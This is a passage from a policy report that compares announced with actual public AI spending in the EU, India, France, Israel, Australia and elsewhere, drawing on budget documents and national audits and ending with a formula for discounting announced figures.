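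The gap will be longer for the gigafactories. Bidders have until February to apply, and EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027. It expects them to start operating within 18 months, so a winner that takes the full 18 months would open in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. The current long-term EU budget ends in December 2027. If EuroHPC signs contracts that year and pays for computing time as it uses it, the firm €1 billion will appear as a commitment in this budget and mostly as payments in the next. Low payments in 2027 would therefore be normal, but a lack of signed contracts at the end of that year would be a warning sign.

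Readers should be able to check this in EuroHPC's annual accounts and activity reports, which record commitments, payments and amounts still owed. These usually come out several months after the year ends.

### The smaller sites that went ahead

The AI Factories have a better record. EuroHPC selected 19 of them in three rounds between December 2024 and October 2025, and puts the investment at €2.6 billion in its slides for gigafactory bidders. It has also deployed 12 supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, one of Europe's first exascale machines. Britain will not have a comparable machine until 2028.

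This program had advantages that the gigafactories lack. EuroHPC had existed since 2018 and had experience buying supercomputers with member states. It attached the new sites to its existing network, and a June 2024 amendment gave it the legal power to do so six months before the first selection. The legal basis for the gigafactories came eleven months after they were announced.

The €10 billion that the Commission cited for AI Factories in 2025 also covers supercomputing, spans 2021–2027 and, according to Warso and Keseru, includes contributions from private partners, so the €2.6 billion should not be expressed as a share of it. It is also separate from the €10 billion of public money for gigafactories. The 19 sites may not all be finished. Warso and Keseru call them operational, but EuroHPC said in July 2026 that it was overseeing their "implementation".

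### Whether outsiders can trace the money

In a study Open Future published on June 23, 2026, Warso and Keseru reviewed the databases needed to calculate how much the EU spends on AI, but did not attempt the calculation themselves. They checked what each database covers, how often it is updated and whether researchers can download its data in bulk. They also mapped the programs and institutions through which the money passes.

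The amount of public detail about spending depends heavily on who manages the money. When the Commission gives a grant directly, its databases show the recipient and the amount. When a regional authority spends EU funds, the records start in national systems, and only part of the detail reaches the Commission. When the money goes through the European Investment Fund, which invests in venture capital funds, the public can see how much each fund received and which companies benefited, but not how much each company got.

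These systems have no common label for AI, which is the larger obstacle. Horizon Europe projects carry subject tags, regional funds have no AI category, and the European Investment Bank's project list can only be searched by keyword. Despite its name, line 02 04 03 covers only one objective of one program and leaves out Horizon Europe, the EU's main source of AI grants.

Private data are no more consistent. A search for AI companies founded in Europe since 2020 returned 8,036 in the Crunchbase database and 13,361 in Dealroom's, 66% more. Anyone checking whether the €150 billion arrives will get different answers from different databases.

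The study also gives an example of old money presented as new. In 2018 the Commission set a goal of at least €1 billion a year for AI from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, and it later announced the same amount from the same programs as part of its Apply AI Strategy.

The study leaves out what member states spend from their own budgets, a large omission because states are supposed to provide half the public money for gigafactories. As a review of sources, it also shows that the total is hard to verify but does not estimate how far the real figure falls below it. Even careful readers can confuse the categories. Open Future's own summary of the study, EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), describes a €50 billion InvestAI facility, while the study gives €20 billion.

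### The targets from 2018

The EU was funding AI before InvestAI. In 2018 the Commission set targets for the EU's own money and much larger ones for all public and private AI investment in the EU. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, examined the EU's record on AI funding in May 2024.

| Target | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €1.5 billion from the EU budget | 2018–2020 | Nearly met |
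| €2 billion from the EU budget | 2021–2022 | About €1.4 billion, or 70% |
| At least €20 billion from all sources | By the end of 2020 | Not an EU budget figure |
| €20 billion a year from all sources | The following decade | Not an EU budget figure |

The auditors blamed the €600 million shortfall on the late adoption of Horizon Europe, which was supposed to start in 2021. The Commission could not award grants from the program before it legally existed. American stopgap laws cause similar trouble for new programs, but in this case even the EU's established research program had to wait for a new legal basis.

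Much of the €600 million may only have been delayed. Horizon Europe runs until 2027, and the Commission could still reach €7 billion over seven years by providing €1.12 billion a year from 2023 on, 12% more than the yearly target. But 2021 and 2022 were the two years before generative AI became widely used, and later funding could not make up for the time lost by European laboratories that waited for grants then.

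The 2018 target was €20 billion a year for a decade, which adds up to the same €200 billion announced in Paris. Warso and Keseru nevertheless call the Paris figure a tenfold increase on the 2018 ambition. The InvestAI announcement gives no period for the money. If it arrives over five years, it doubles the earlier pace, and if it takes ten, it repeats the old target. Open Future's *From frameworks to factories* (2026) mentions a further €100 billion in the EU's later "tech sovereignty package", which makes the missing dates matter more.

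Spending the money also did not guarantee results. The auditors found that AI projects under Horizon 2020, the previous research program, produced 0.65 patent applications per €10 million, compared with 0.87 for the program as a whole, though patents are a crude measure for a field that publishes much of its work openly. The EU also funded three separate, uncoordinated projects to classify AI technologies, which is hard to defend, especially since it still has no common classification.

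### The Commission's reply on tagging

The auditors recommended a consistent system for tagging AI support across all EU spending, and wanted the Commission to build on the tags Horizon Europe had already introduced.

The Commission refused. According to Science|Business, it argued that tracking climate, biodiversity and gender equality was already a "work-intensive process" and that another category would burden grant recipients and national authorities. It also rejected targets specific to AI, saying that the technology changes too fast and the main programs have their own indicators. But it agreed to update its investment targets and pointed to €440 million that the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, had given AI companies in 2021–2023. In November 2024 the member states' governments sided with the Commission.

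The objection about cost has some merit. The United States tags AI research across agencies, but its health institutes appear to have applied one fixed percentage to three years of data-management research. A compulsory European system could cost money and still produce the same kind of number, which people would trust more than they should.

Still, the Commission keeps announcing totals for AI. It cannot show that it provides €1 billion a year without deciding which projects count, so it already does some of this work. Publishing the list of projects behind each total would cost less than tagging the whole budget, and would let outsiders spot money that the Commission has announced twice.

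### The AI Office

The European AI Office opened in May 2024. It supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, under the AI Act, which makes it the closest EU counterpart to CAISI and the British institute. Unlike those two bodies, it works under a law that places duties on the companies it oversees.

The InvestAI announcement gives no sum for the office, and the office is not on Warso and Keseru's list of programs that fund AI. The office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency with its own accounts, so its cost has to be worked out by adding up staff pay, model-testing contracts and computing, which do not all come from the same part of the EU budget.

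The British institute's budget is £66 million a year, or about €78 million. An annual budget of that size for the AI Office would equal 0.04% of the €200 billion, or about 8% of the firm EU money for gigafactories. The Commission could double or halve such a budget without visibly changing the headline figure.

The computing sites might help the office indirectly, because public authorities are among their intended users. For now, the number of technical staff the office employs and the number of models they can examine in a year are better measures of the EU's oversight capacity.

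## The IndiaAI Mission: a five-year outlay against yearly spending

The IndiaAI Mission, India's main AI program, has its own line in the national budget, so outsiders can compare what the government planned, revised and spent each year. This is rarely possible for British or European AI programs. On March 7, 2024, the cabinet approved 10,371.92 crore rupees for the mission over five years (a crore is ten million). That is about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time. In the announcement, PIB's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024), the government also promised more than 10,000 GPUs for AI developers.

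The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the mission through a division called IndiaAI. In an answer to parliament, MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a minister divided the outlay like this:

| Component | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
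| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

### Budgeted, revised and spent

India's fiscal year runs from April 1 to March 31. The yearly figures below come from the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a report by members of both houses of parliament.

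| Crore rupees | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | 2026-27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry asked for | 551.75 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Budget estimate | 551.75 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Revised estimate | 173 | 800 | Due February 2027 |
| Spent | 19.24 | 256.86 by December 31 | |
| Revised / budget | 31% | 40% | |
| Spent / revised | 11% | 32% by December 31 | |
| Spent / budget | 3.5% | 13% by December 31 | |

The 32% covers only nine months. Spending at an even pace would have reached 75% by then, and the ministry as a whole had reached 64%, so the mission was well behind both. The full-year figure for 2025-26 should appear with the next budget, in February 2027.

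By March 2027, three of the mission's five budget years will be over. Even if the mission spends all of the 800 crore and the 1,000 crore, its three-year total will be 1,819 crore, or about 18% of the outlay. To use the rest, it would then have to spend about 4,280 crore in each of the last two years, more than four times its 2026-27 budget.

Underspending explains only part of the shortfall. The three original budgets add up to 3,552 crore, which is 34% of the outlay, whereas an even split would give 60%. About three fifths of the shortfall against an even split therefore came from the budgets themselves. An even split is a slightly too strict benchmark, because the skills money covers eight years instead of five.

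### What the other official figures measure

Another official figure for the first year, 21.79 crore instead of 19.24 crore, comes from a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, on February 13, 2026. According to veda.ng, a website that analyzed the answer, the ministry reported 400.94 crore "received by IndiaAI" up to February 9. *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* (Singh, 2026) divides this total into 21.79 crore for 2024-25 and 379.15 crore for 2025-26.

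These are releases, meaning money the ministry gave to IndiaAI, which then had to pay cloud companies, students and others. The ministry told the committee that it releases grants just in time and that agencies return any money unused at year-end to the government's main account. IndiaAI may therefore have received 21.79 crore in the first year and returned 2.55 crore, leaving 19.24 crore. No published document confirms this, but it fits the rules and the difference is tiny. The 19.24 crore figure is better for a conversion ratio because it comes from the same accounts as the budget and revised estimates.

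The two figures for 2025-26 are also compatible, because the 256.86 crore is spending up to December 31 and the 379.15 crore is releases up to February 9. If IndiaAI spent nearly everything it received, spending rose by about 122 crore in 40 days, over three times the earlier daily pace. At that pace the year would have ended at around 530 crore, or two thirds of the revised estimate. Heavier spending in March could have raised the total further.

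By February 9 IndiaAI had received only 401 crore for all its work, so it can't have paid out more than 1,100 crore in computing subsidies alone. The 1,100 crore figure appears in a budget note by Takshashila, an Indian think tank, which also found that over 85% of the subsidies went to developers of Indian AI models.

Takshashila's figure looks like an earlier total of the allocations listed on the mission's own website. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* lists each approved applicant, the GPUs and subsidy "allocated" to it, and a date by which it must start using them. The allocations total 1,325.87 crore. An allocation is close to an obligation, though a weaker one if an applicant can lose it by starting late. According to Singh, the largest known commitment to a single developer is 1,058.52 crore, for BharatGen, a consortium led by the technology institute IIT Bombay. That is more than two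 and a half times everything IndiaAI had received.

| Crore rupees | How people describe it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1,325.87 | "Allocated" | Subsidies granted to approved users, mostly not yet paid |
| Over 1,100 | "Disbursed" or "spent" | Probably an earlier total of the same allocations |
| 800 | "Spent" in 2025-26 | The revised estimate |
| 400.94 | "Received by IndiaAI" | Releases up to February 9, 2026 |
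| 276.10 | "Actual" | Spending up to December 31, 2025 |

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* contains two of these mistakes. It describes the 1,100 crore as spent under the whole mission, and it quotes Ankush Sabharwal, who runs the Indian AI company CoRover, as saying that the 2026-27 budget is 25% above last year's "real spending" of 800 crore. Real spending was probably well below 800 crore, which would strengthen Sabharwal's argument that the smaller budget is not a retreat. Rohit Kumar of the consulting firm The Quantum Hub replied that officials had earlier talked of expanding the mission to 20,000 crore. Both points are valid, because the budget is higher than last year's spending but lower than what was planned.

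### Why the mission spent so little

The procurement schedule explains most of the first year's low spending. MeitY invited cloud companies to offer computing on August 16, 2024 and closed the bidding on November 28. The winners received letters of intent on February 7, 2025 and had six months to install their GPUs, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. Only companies that had connected their GPUs to the mission's portal could receive work, and Communications Today reported that the first three were ready in late April, after the fiscal year had ended.

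In December 2024 the ministry was also still consulting on how to finance startups and support Indian models. These two components and computing make up 82% of the outlay, so nine months into the year the ministry had no way to pay out most of the mission's money. The parts that had started were small, and included eight research projects on responsible AI and fellowships for up to 900 engineering students a year. Singh argues that the cabinet approved the money before the government had designed the equity stakes, milestone grants and cloud credits needed to distribute it.

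Figures for the ministry's other programs support this explanation. In 2024-25, its long-running research program for electronics and computing spent 99% of its revised estimate. Its newer program for chip factories spent 17%, partly because companies needed time to meet the conditions for signing agreements.

Spending in the second year depended on how much computing people used, because the government subsidizes the use of most of the GPUs instead of buying them. According to an answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), it covers up to 40% of an eligible user's computing costs, and the average price in the first tender was 115 rupees per GPU-hour. At that price, the subsidy is at most 46 rupees an hour, or about 0.04 crore for a GPU that runs all year. The table applies this rate to GPU counts from an IndiaAI letter to cloud companies, which veda.ng cites from the *Economic Times*.

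| | GPUs | Subsidy if they ran all year (crore) |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by cloud companies | 33,099 | 1,334 |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 509 |
| In use | 7,418 | 299 |

This calculation is rough because prices vary by chip and some users may get more than 40%. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* cites an unnamed person who said the government covers all computing costs for training foundation models. But in the best-documented case, Sarvam, a startup building a large Indian model, reportedly received 98.68 crore toward a bill of 246.71 crore, or 40%. Though rough, the calculation shows that a mission with 7,418 GPUs in use would have trouble spending 2,000 crore a year, however willing the government was to pay.

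telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the low use to slow installation, slow allocation and users who were short of money. A startup that has to pay 60% of the bill may not be able to afford even a generous discount.

Low spending also reduced later budgets. The finance ministry cut the 2025-26 figure because MeitY had spent little in the first half of the year, and the finance ministry also considers past spending when it sets the next budget. MeitY asked for 2,000 crore for 2026-27 and got half. It can ask for more at the revised stage, but it left the mission off the list of priority programs it gave the committee for that year.

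The unspent part of the outlay may still be spent after the five years end. In 2010 the cabinet approved the National Knowledge Network, which connects universities and research institutes, for ten years at 5,990 crore. The government then extended it a year at a time for six years and raised the outlay to 7,188 crore. If it extends the AI mission in the same way, much of the shortfall will prove to be delayed spending.

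### Whether the computing arrived anyway

In its defense, the government says it got far more computing than it had promised. PIB's *Transforming India with AI* (2025) reports 38,000 GPUs "deployed" against the original target of 10,000, at a subsidized price of 65 rupees an hour.

The 38,000 GPUs are those that private cloud companies have agreed to supply, and the government began counting them before all were installed. In mid-2025, Outlook Business reported that companies had installed about 17,000. Two of the ten suppliers from the first round, including Jio Platforms, had installed none, though their deadline had not passed. The 65-rupee rate is close to the price of basic chips. For an Nvidia H100, a chip suited to training large models, the lowest bid was 153 rupees an hour before any subsidy.

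The mission still beat its supply target of 10,000 chips, even counting only the 17,000 installed by mid-2025 or the 12,638 that IndiaAI had assigned to users. The number in use was about a quarter below the target and a fifth of the headline figure. This is a respectable result for the money. Because the government pays for use, the cloud companies bore the cost of idle machines, which would have been hundreds of crore. If their chips stay idle, they may offer less or charge more in the next tender.

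Use seems to be growing, though the figures are incomplete. The ministry had approved 190 computing projects by March 2026, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026), and 237 by August. Government bodies accounted for 78 of the 190, startups and small firms for 46, and researchers for 27. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) puts the computing approved for the 237 projects at 9.3 million GPU-hours, enough to run 38,000 GPUs for about ten days. That total must leave out some of the largest users, because Sarvam's reported allotment of 4,096 H100s for six months alone comes to almost 18 million GPU-hours.

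The mission has also produced models. By August the government had selected 20 proposals, against a target of 15 to 20. Sarvam has released two models trained on the mission's computing, and BharatGen has released one with 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The mission's target is models with more than 100 billion parameters.

Delivery looks worse outside computing and models. In March 2026, when a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house, asked for spending by year and component, the ministry gave only the five-year outlay for each component. The same answer, MeitY's *इंडिया एआई मिशन का कार्यान्वयन* (2026) ("Implementation of the IndiaAI Mission"), lists support for more than 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students among the mission's achievements, but these figures are its targets. ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence,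 543 Data Labs* (2026), published four months later, reports 686 fellowships awarded, about 5% of the combined target.

Private companies paid for the computing equipment, so low government spending did not mean that little computing was delivered. For fellowships, the shortage of recipients matches the shortage of spending much more closely because the government must pay each student.

### The money for safe and trusted AI

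The cabinet set aside 20.46 crore for safe and trusted AI, about 0.2% of the outlay. That is roughly $2.5 million over five years, less than two weeks of the British institute's budget. The mission's allowance for overheads and contingency is five times as large. The government spent 65 crore, over three times the safety allocation, on the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*.

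By December 2025 the mission had selected 13 safety projects, on subjects such as making models forget data, reducing bias and auditing algorithms. An equal split of the whole allocation would give each project about 1.6 crore, or $190,000. That could pay a university team for a few years, but the split would leave nothing for an institute.

MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) announced such an institute early that year, and the ministry invited partner institutions to join in May. A network of universities can be cheap because its members already pay their own staff, so more people may eventually work on safety than the budget suggests. But testing advanced models also takes computing. At the lowest bid price, all 20.46 crore would rent about 150 H100s for one year, with nothing left for salaries. IndiaAI could supply the institute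 from its much larger computing budget, which would cost little while so many GPUs are idle.

The government has not published how much the institute has received. When MeitY described the safety component to parliament in December 2024, it mentioned research projects and guidelines but no institute. In March 2026, more than a year after announcing the institute, MeitY still gave the allocation as 20.46 crore, so it doesn't seem to have added money for it. On July 29, 2026, the minister of state, Jitin Prasada, told the Lok Sabha that the institute was still "being established".

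## Where the money was lost, and what auditors found elsewhere

The table compares the eight cases. The CHIPS and Science Act has two rows because Congress funded its two parts differently, and the National AI Research Resource and the Genesis Mission each have their own row.

| Case | Announced figure | Latest stage reached | Conversion ratio | Stage of greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act, NSF's budget | $62.1 billion authorized, 2023–2026 | Appropriated | 59% (appropriated / authorized, 2023–2026) | Vote |
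| CHIPS Act, chip research fund | $11 billion | Partly paid | 4.6% (paid / appropriated, 2022–2026) | Cancellation of signed awards |
| National AI Research Resource | $2.6 billion over six years | Operating center awarded | 7% (appropriated for 2026 / average planned year) | Vote |
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | First projects selected | None, no years given | Not yet known |
| NSF research money | $8.1 billion appropriated for 2026 | Partly committed | 79% (committed / appropriated, 2026) | Signing of grants |
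| CAISI | $27 million requested for 2027 | Stopgap law | 37% (stopgap rate / request, 2027 so far) | Vote, still pending |
| UK AISI | £240 million in 2025 | Institute operating | None, no published outturn | None found |
| UK public computing | £1.6 billion in 2023 | £300 million distributed; new machine's building under way | 19% (distributed / planned, by August 2024) | Allocation to a department |
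| EU InvestAI | €200 billion | Tender open | None, no years given | Other payers' money |
| IndiaAI Mission | 10,372 crore rupees over five years | Partly paid | 3.5% (spent / budgeted, 2024–25) | Spending |

Ranking the programs by these ratios would be a mistake because they measure different things. NSF's 59% compares two decisions by Congress, whereas India's 3.5% compares cash with a budget in the mission's first year, when most programs pay out little. The $2.6 billion for the National AI Research Resource was a task force's estimate, and no government had promised to pay it. The British institute shows that a missing ratio is not a bad sign.

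### Five causes, and when an observer could have seen them

| Cause | Cases | Visible on the day of the announcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Never voted | NSF's authorizations, National AI Research Resource, CAISI's increase (so far), Edinburgh supercomputer | Yes |
| Inflated by other payers' money | InvestAI, part of the Genesis Mission | Yes, though often without a breakdown |
| Slow to spend | IndiaAI, chip research fund until 2025 | Partly |
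| Canceled by a new government | Chip research fund, UK public computing | Only the date of the next election |
| Voted and held back | NSF research money in 2026 | No |

Spotting the first two causes took no forecasting skill. The science half of the CHIPS Act only authorized its budgets, the British government's 2023 table of costs had no line for the Edinburgh machine, and the European Commission spoke of "mobilising" money rather than of spending it.

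Warning signs are easy to find after a program has failed, but some of the same signs appeared in programs that delivered. Britain's AI Research Resource, for example, had no line in the 2023 table either.

An observer could partly predict slow spending by checking whether an agency already had a way to pay the money out. Neither India's ministry nor the US Commerce Department had one at the start. NSF did, so this check would not have predicted its 2026 shortfall.

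Slow spending also made the two cancellations larger, because both new governments mostly canceled money that their predecessors had not yet paid out.

### Governments that cannot say what they spend on AI

These eight cases are well known partly because something went wrong in several of them, so they may exaggerate how often AI money goes missing. National audit offices provide a partial check. Twelve of them, led by Israel's, worked together on the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), which EUROSAI, the European association of audit offices, published in March.

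Only five of the 11 offices that answered the budget question reported a clearly defined AI budget in their country. The other governments fund AI from digital, innovation or ministry budgets, often with EU money added. The joint chapter on budgets covers how governments plan and classify AI money but not how much they spent, so it can't show whether the money usually arrives, only that this would be hard to find out in most of these countries.

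The national reports give examples. Latvia has no common method for recording AI investment, so its auditors could not separate AI from other digital spending. Estonia planned €60 million for AI in 2024–2026, but only €12 million of that was for building AI systems. The rest was for supporting work such as research, training and computing. The ministry in charge had not written a report on the results of any of its AI strategies.

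Five offices described how their governments divide the money. Computing often took the largest share (49% in one example), while regulation and governance usually received little, where governments tracked that spending at all. Latvia's government expects to spend about €1 million a year to carry out the EU's AI Act. India's allocation of 0.2% to safe and trusted AI is therefore an extreme case of a common pattern, although oversight should cost less than research because it needs less equipment.

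### Slow spending in France and Israel

*La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, is the most complete record from outside the eight cases. It tracks the second phase of the French AI strategy from its announcement in November 2021 to the money paid out. The first two rows below use a more detailed breakdown from an earlier French audit, reprinted by EUROSAI.

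| Stage | € million | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, all payers | 2,137 | |
| Announced, French public money | 1,545 | 72% |
| Programmed (set aside in the France 2030 investment plan) | 1,055 | 68% |
| Committed by June 30, 2025 | 830 | 79% |
| Paid by June 30, 2025 | 289 | 35% |

Payments were 35% of commitments, and the auditors' summary gives that figure as the rate at which the government had used the budget. But payments were 27% of the programmed budget and 14% of the original headline figure.

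The announced total exceeded the money paid out by €1,848 million. Private and EU money accounts for €592 million of this gap, and the lower programmed budget for €490 million. The government had committed another €541 million but not yet paid it, much of it for multi-year projects. It had not committed the remaining €225 million.

The auditors describe the programmed budget as a third below the announcement. That may overstate the cut, because the €1,545 million announced included €288 million from other state and local budgets, while the €1,055 million programmed covers only France 2030. The national investment money alone fell 16%, from €1,257 million to €1,055 million.

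The government cut the total budget for "AI Clusters", university centers for AI research and training, from €450 million to €360 million. It also shortened their contracts from seven years to five, so average yearly funding rose from €64 million to €72 million.

Delay did more damage to the clusters. Candidates submitted their bids about a year after the announcement, and the state made its first commitments two years after that, in late 2024, partly because any investment above €15 million needs the prime minister's approval, which takes several months. A further €40 million for research chairs had no agency to run the competition, and the government moved it to the strategy's third phase. Adding up the three phases could therefore count those chairs twice.

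France's first phase, from 2018 to 2022, went better. The state planned €1,527 million and provided about €1,300 million, or 85%, though the auditors warned that nobody had tracked the money properly. Research did best, with €554.6 million committed against €445 million planned, or 125%. If the two totals are comparable, everything else (including defense, public services and business) received about 69% of its planned funding. Most of the research money went out through calls for projects, which French research agencies already knew how to run.

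Israel's program was slower. In August 2021 its government approved about 550 million shekels (roughly $150 million) for a first phase running through 2023. The State Comptroller of Israel found in *Artificial Intelligence – National Preparedness* (2024) that agencies had used 220 million, or 40%. That figure counts signed agreements, including tens of millions of shekels for work not yet done, so it should be compared with the 79% France had committed, not the 27% it had paid.

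Computing accounts for most of the Israeli shortfall. Agencies used 30 million of the 270 million shekels approved for it, or 11%. The unused 240 million is 73% of the whole gap. Agencies used 68% of the money approved for everything else. The defense ministry's research directorate had agreed to build infrastructure for training large models but did not. It signed a 37-million-shekel contract for a Hebrew and Arabic language model on December 31, 2023, the last day of the phase. If it had signed a day later, the share of the total budget used would have been 33%.

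When war broke out in October 2023, the phase had less than three months left, so the war can explain only a small part of the delay. The Comptroller put more weight on the lack of any body with overall responsibility. A voluntary forum of agencies ran the program and had no budget authority of its own.

One Israeli expert group proposed 10 billion shekels and another about 5 billion, but the government approved about 1 billion over two phases. The larger figures were only recommendations, like the American commission's $32 billion target.

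Lithuania's delay was milder. By early 2025, its government had allocated €29.6 million, or 70%, of the €42.35 million it had earmarked for language data and tools for AI, with six years of the program left. Projects started late, and public bodies will get the results a year later than planned.

### Changes of government in Israel and Australia

In the American and British cases, new governments canceled their predecessors' programs. A change of government can also slow a program without ending it, as happened in Israel and Australia.

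Israel's Ministry of Innovation published a national AI program in January 2023, just after a new government took office, and then did little to carry it out. The new government did approve up to 500 million shekels in February 2023 for a second phase of the existing program, but the agencies took until September 2024 to sign the agreement they needed to start. The Comptroller reported an estimate that they would use only about 10% of the money in the first two of the four planned years.

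Australia's conservative Coalition government announced its AI Action Plan in 2021 and lost power in May 2022. The new Labor government reviewed its predecessor's spending "line by line" and found A$22 billion in savings, according to InnovationAus, a technology news outlet. Labor kept the AI plan's A$113 million in its first budget, including A$40.5 million for that year.

Most of the shortfall arose before the election. The Coalition had planned to spend A$22 million in the first year, but only about a third was paid out. It had started a National AI Centre and a graduate program. It had also opened two grant programs, worth A$44 million and A$12 million, without announcing any recipients, and had never opened a third, worth A$33.7 million. The three grant programs make up about 72% of the plan's listed parts, which add up to roughly A$125 million, somewhat more than the plan's A$113 million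 total. Labor's review then seems to have delayed the grants further.

The Australian Government still lists the National AI Centre among its programs, along with a network of four AI Adopt Centres for smaller companies. The 2021 plan also included four centers, but it is unclear whether the AI Adopt Centres replaced them or what happened to the rest of the A$113 million.

Australia's later National AI Plan includes A$29.9 million for an AI safety institute and over A$460 million for existing AI programs, according to TelcoNews Australia. About 94% of the combined sum is for the existing programs, and only the institute's share would add to the country's oversight capacity.

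### Systems that ran out of money after launch

The audits also describe a loss that conversion ratios don't capture, because governments did spend the money. EU grants pay for most new AI systems in Estonia's public sector but usually can't cover maintenance. Many of the 130 or so systems on the Estonian government's list are no longer in use or under development. In 2023, North Macedonia launched ADA, a digital assistant for investors that cost €150,000. It stopped working, partly because the government did not renew the developer's contract.

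Payments could equal 100% of the budget for systems like these. The same could happen at an oversight institute that gets a grant for computers but no yearly budget for the people who run them.

### Whether AI programs do worse than ordinary public spending

Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability (PEFA) is an international program that grades how governments manage money. One of its indicators compares a government's total spending with the budget its legislature originally approved. PEFA's *Pillar One* sets these bands:

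| Score | Spending as a share of the approved budget, in at least two of three years |
|---|---|
| A | 95–105% |
| B | 90–110% |
| C | 85–115% |
| D | Anything worse |

The scale in PEFA's *PI-1. Aggregate expenditure outturn* counts overspending as well as underspending, and it allows one bad year in three, whatever the reason. India's AI mission, with an outturn of 3.5% in its first year, would be far outside every passing band.

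That comparison is unfair to AI programs because routine payments such as salaries and pensions make up most of the total, as they do in the US outlay rate. If a government budgeted 1,000 billion, including 1 billion for an AI program, and spent everything except that 1 billion, it would have spent 99.9% of its budget and would still earn an A.

The bands also treat delay the same as loss. If applied to commitments, they would put NIST's AI programs outside the C band in both 2025 and 2026, even though the second year's plan made up for the first year's shortfall. Because PEFA starts from the approved budget, it also can't detect money that a government announced but the legislature never approved, which was a common problem in the eight cases.

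Comparing programs inside one agency is more useful. In 2025 NIST committed a smaller share of its AI money than of its quantum or biotechnology money, and India's AI mission lagged far behind the electronics ministry's long-running research program. But the ministry's newer program for chip factories was almost as slow as the mission, which suggests that the mission was slow more because it was new than because it funded AI. France's experience fits this explanation, since AI research exceeded its plan when existing agencies handed out the money.

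Two agencies and one national strategy are thin evidence, and there seems to be no good dataset on how quickly new programs spend money in their first years. PEFA (2025) counts 750 completed assessments from 2005 to 2024, but its spending indicator is based on each government's total spending and doesn't separate new programs from old ones. AI programs probably spend a smaller share of their budgets than governments as a whole, but it is unknown whether they also spend a smaller share than other new programs that have to build something or choose grant recipients.

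### China and other gaps

China is the largest omission. Its central and local governments announce much of their support for technology through investment funds, and outsiders can rarely match these announcements to published payments. A fund's announced size is often a target for what investors will pay in over many years. That money can come from state-owned banks and companies as well as government budgets. One fund may also invest in another, so adding up the announced sizes can count the same money twice.

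To calculate a conversion ratio, an analyst would need to know how much each investor had paid in and how much the fund had invested in AI. Without those figures, applying an American or Indian ratio to a Chinese fund would be a guess. The resulting estimate could be too high if the fund never raised its full amount, or too low if the announced figure left out cheap land, electricity or computing from a local government. A fund that buys shares in AI companies is in any case weak evidence of oversight capacity, since it doesn't pay anyone to test the companies' models.

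Comparing Chinese announcements with American payments would make China's spending look larger than it is, and the reverse comparison would inflate American spending. European announcements can lead to similar mistakes. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the French government, the deputy Antoine Valentin contrasted an announcement of €109 billion with the auditors' findings. The €109 billion consisted mainly of private investment pledges, so the €289 million the state had paid under its own strategy does not show whether those pledges were kept.

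Other gaps could bias the results in either direction. Japan, South Korea, Canada and the Gulf states are missing, as are classified military programs. Audit offices tend to examine programs they suspect of having problems, which would make AI spending look worse than it is. But nobody can find a shortfall unless a government publishes usable accounts, so the countries with the poorest records may have no ratio.

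## How to discount an announced figure

Some announced figures consisted mostly of money from other sources, some were never put to a vote, and a few were paid out more or less in full. Cutting every figure by the same percentage would therefore overrate some programs and underrate others. A forecaster can do better by working out how much of the figure is new public money, finding the stage it has reached, and estimating what could happen at each remaining stage.

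### The formula

The first calculation gives the new public money per year for the stated purpose:

N = (A − O − R − X) ÷ Y

The second takes one year of that money through the stages it has not yet passed:

F(k) = N × (p₁ × s₁) × (p₂ × s₂) × … × r(k)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Announced figure |
| O | Money from other payers, such as companies |
| R | Repeated money, from an existing budget or an earlier announcement |
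| X | Money for purposes other than the one in question |
| Y | Number of years the figure covers |
| N | New public money per year |
| p | Chance that the money passes a stage, if it passed all the earlier ones |
| s | Share of the money that survives the stage, if it passes |
| r(k) | Share that the agency uses k years after receiving the money |
| F(k) | Expected use of one year's money, k years after the agency receives it |

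"Use" can mean commitments, outturn or cash, but the forecaster has to choose one and keep to it. The r values add up to 100% if the agency can carry over all unused money, and to less if some of it lapses.

The invented program from the start of the report announced 1,000 million over five years, including 400 million of private money and 150 million of old money. The first formula gives an average of 90 million a year, but the government planned 50 million for the first year and 100 million for each of the others. A published yearly plan should therefore replace this average wherever one exists.

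Merging p and s into one number hides the difference between a 50% chance of all the money and a guaranteed half of it. The two have the same average, but they are very different for an institute deciding how many people to hire.

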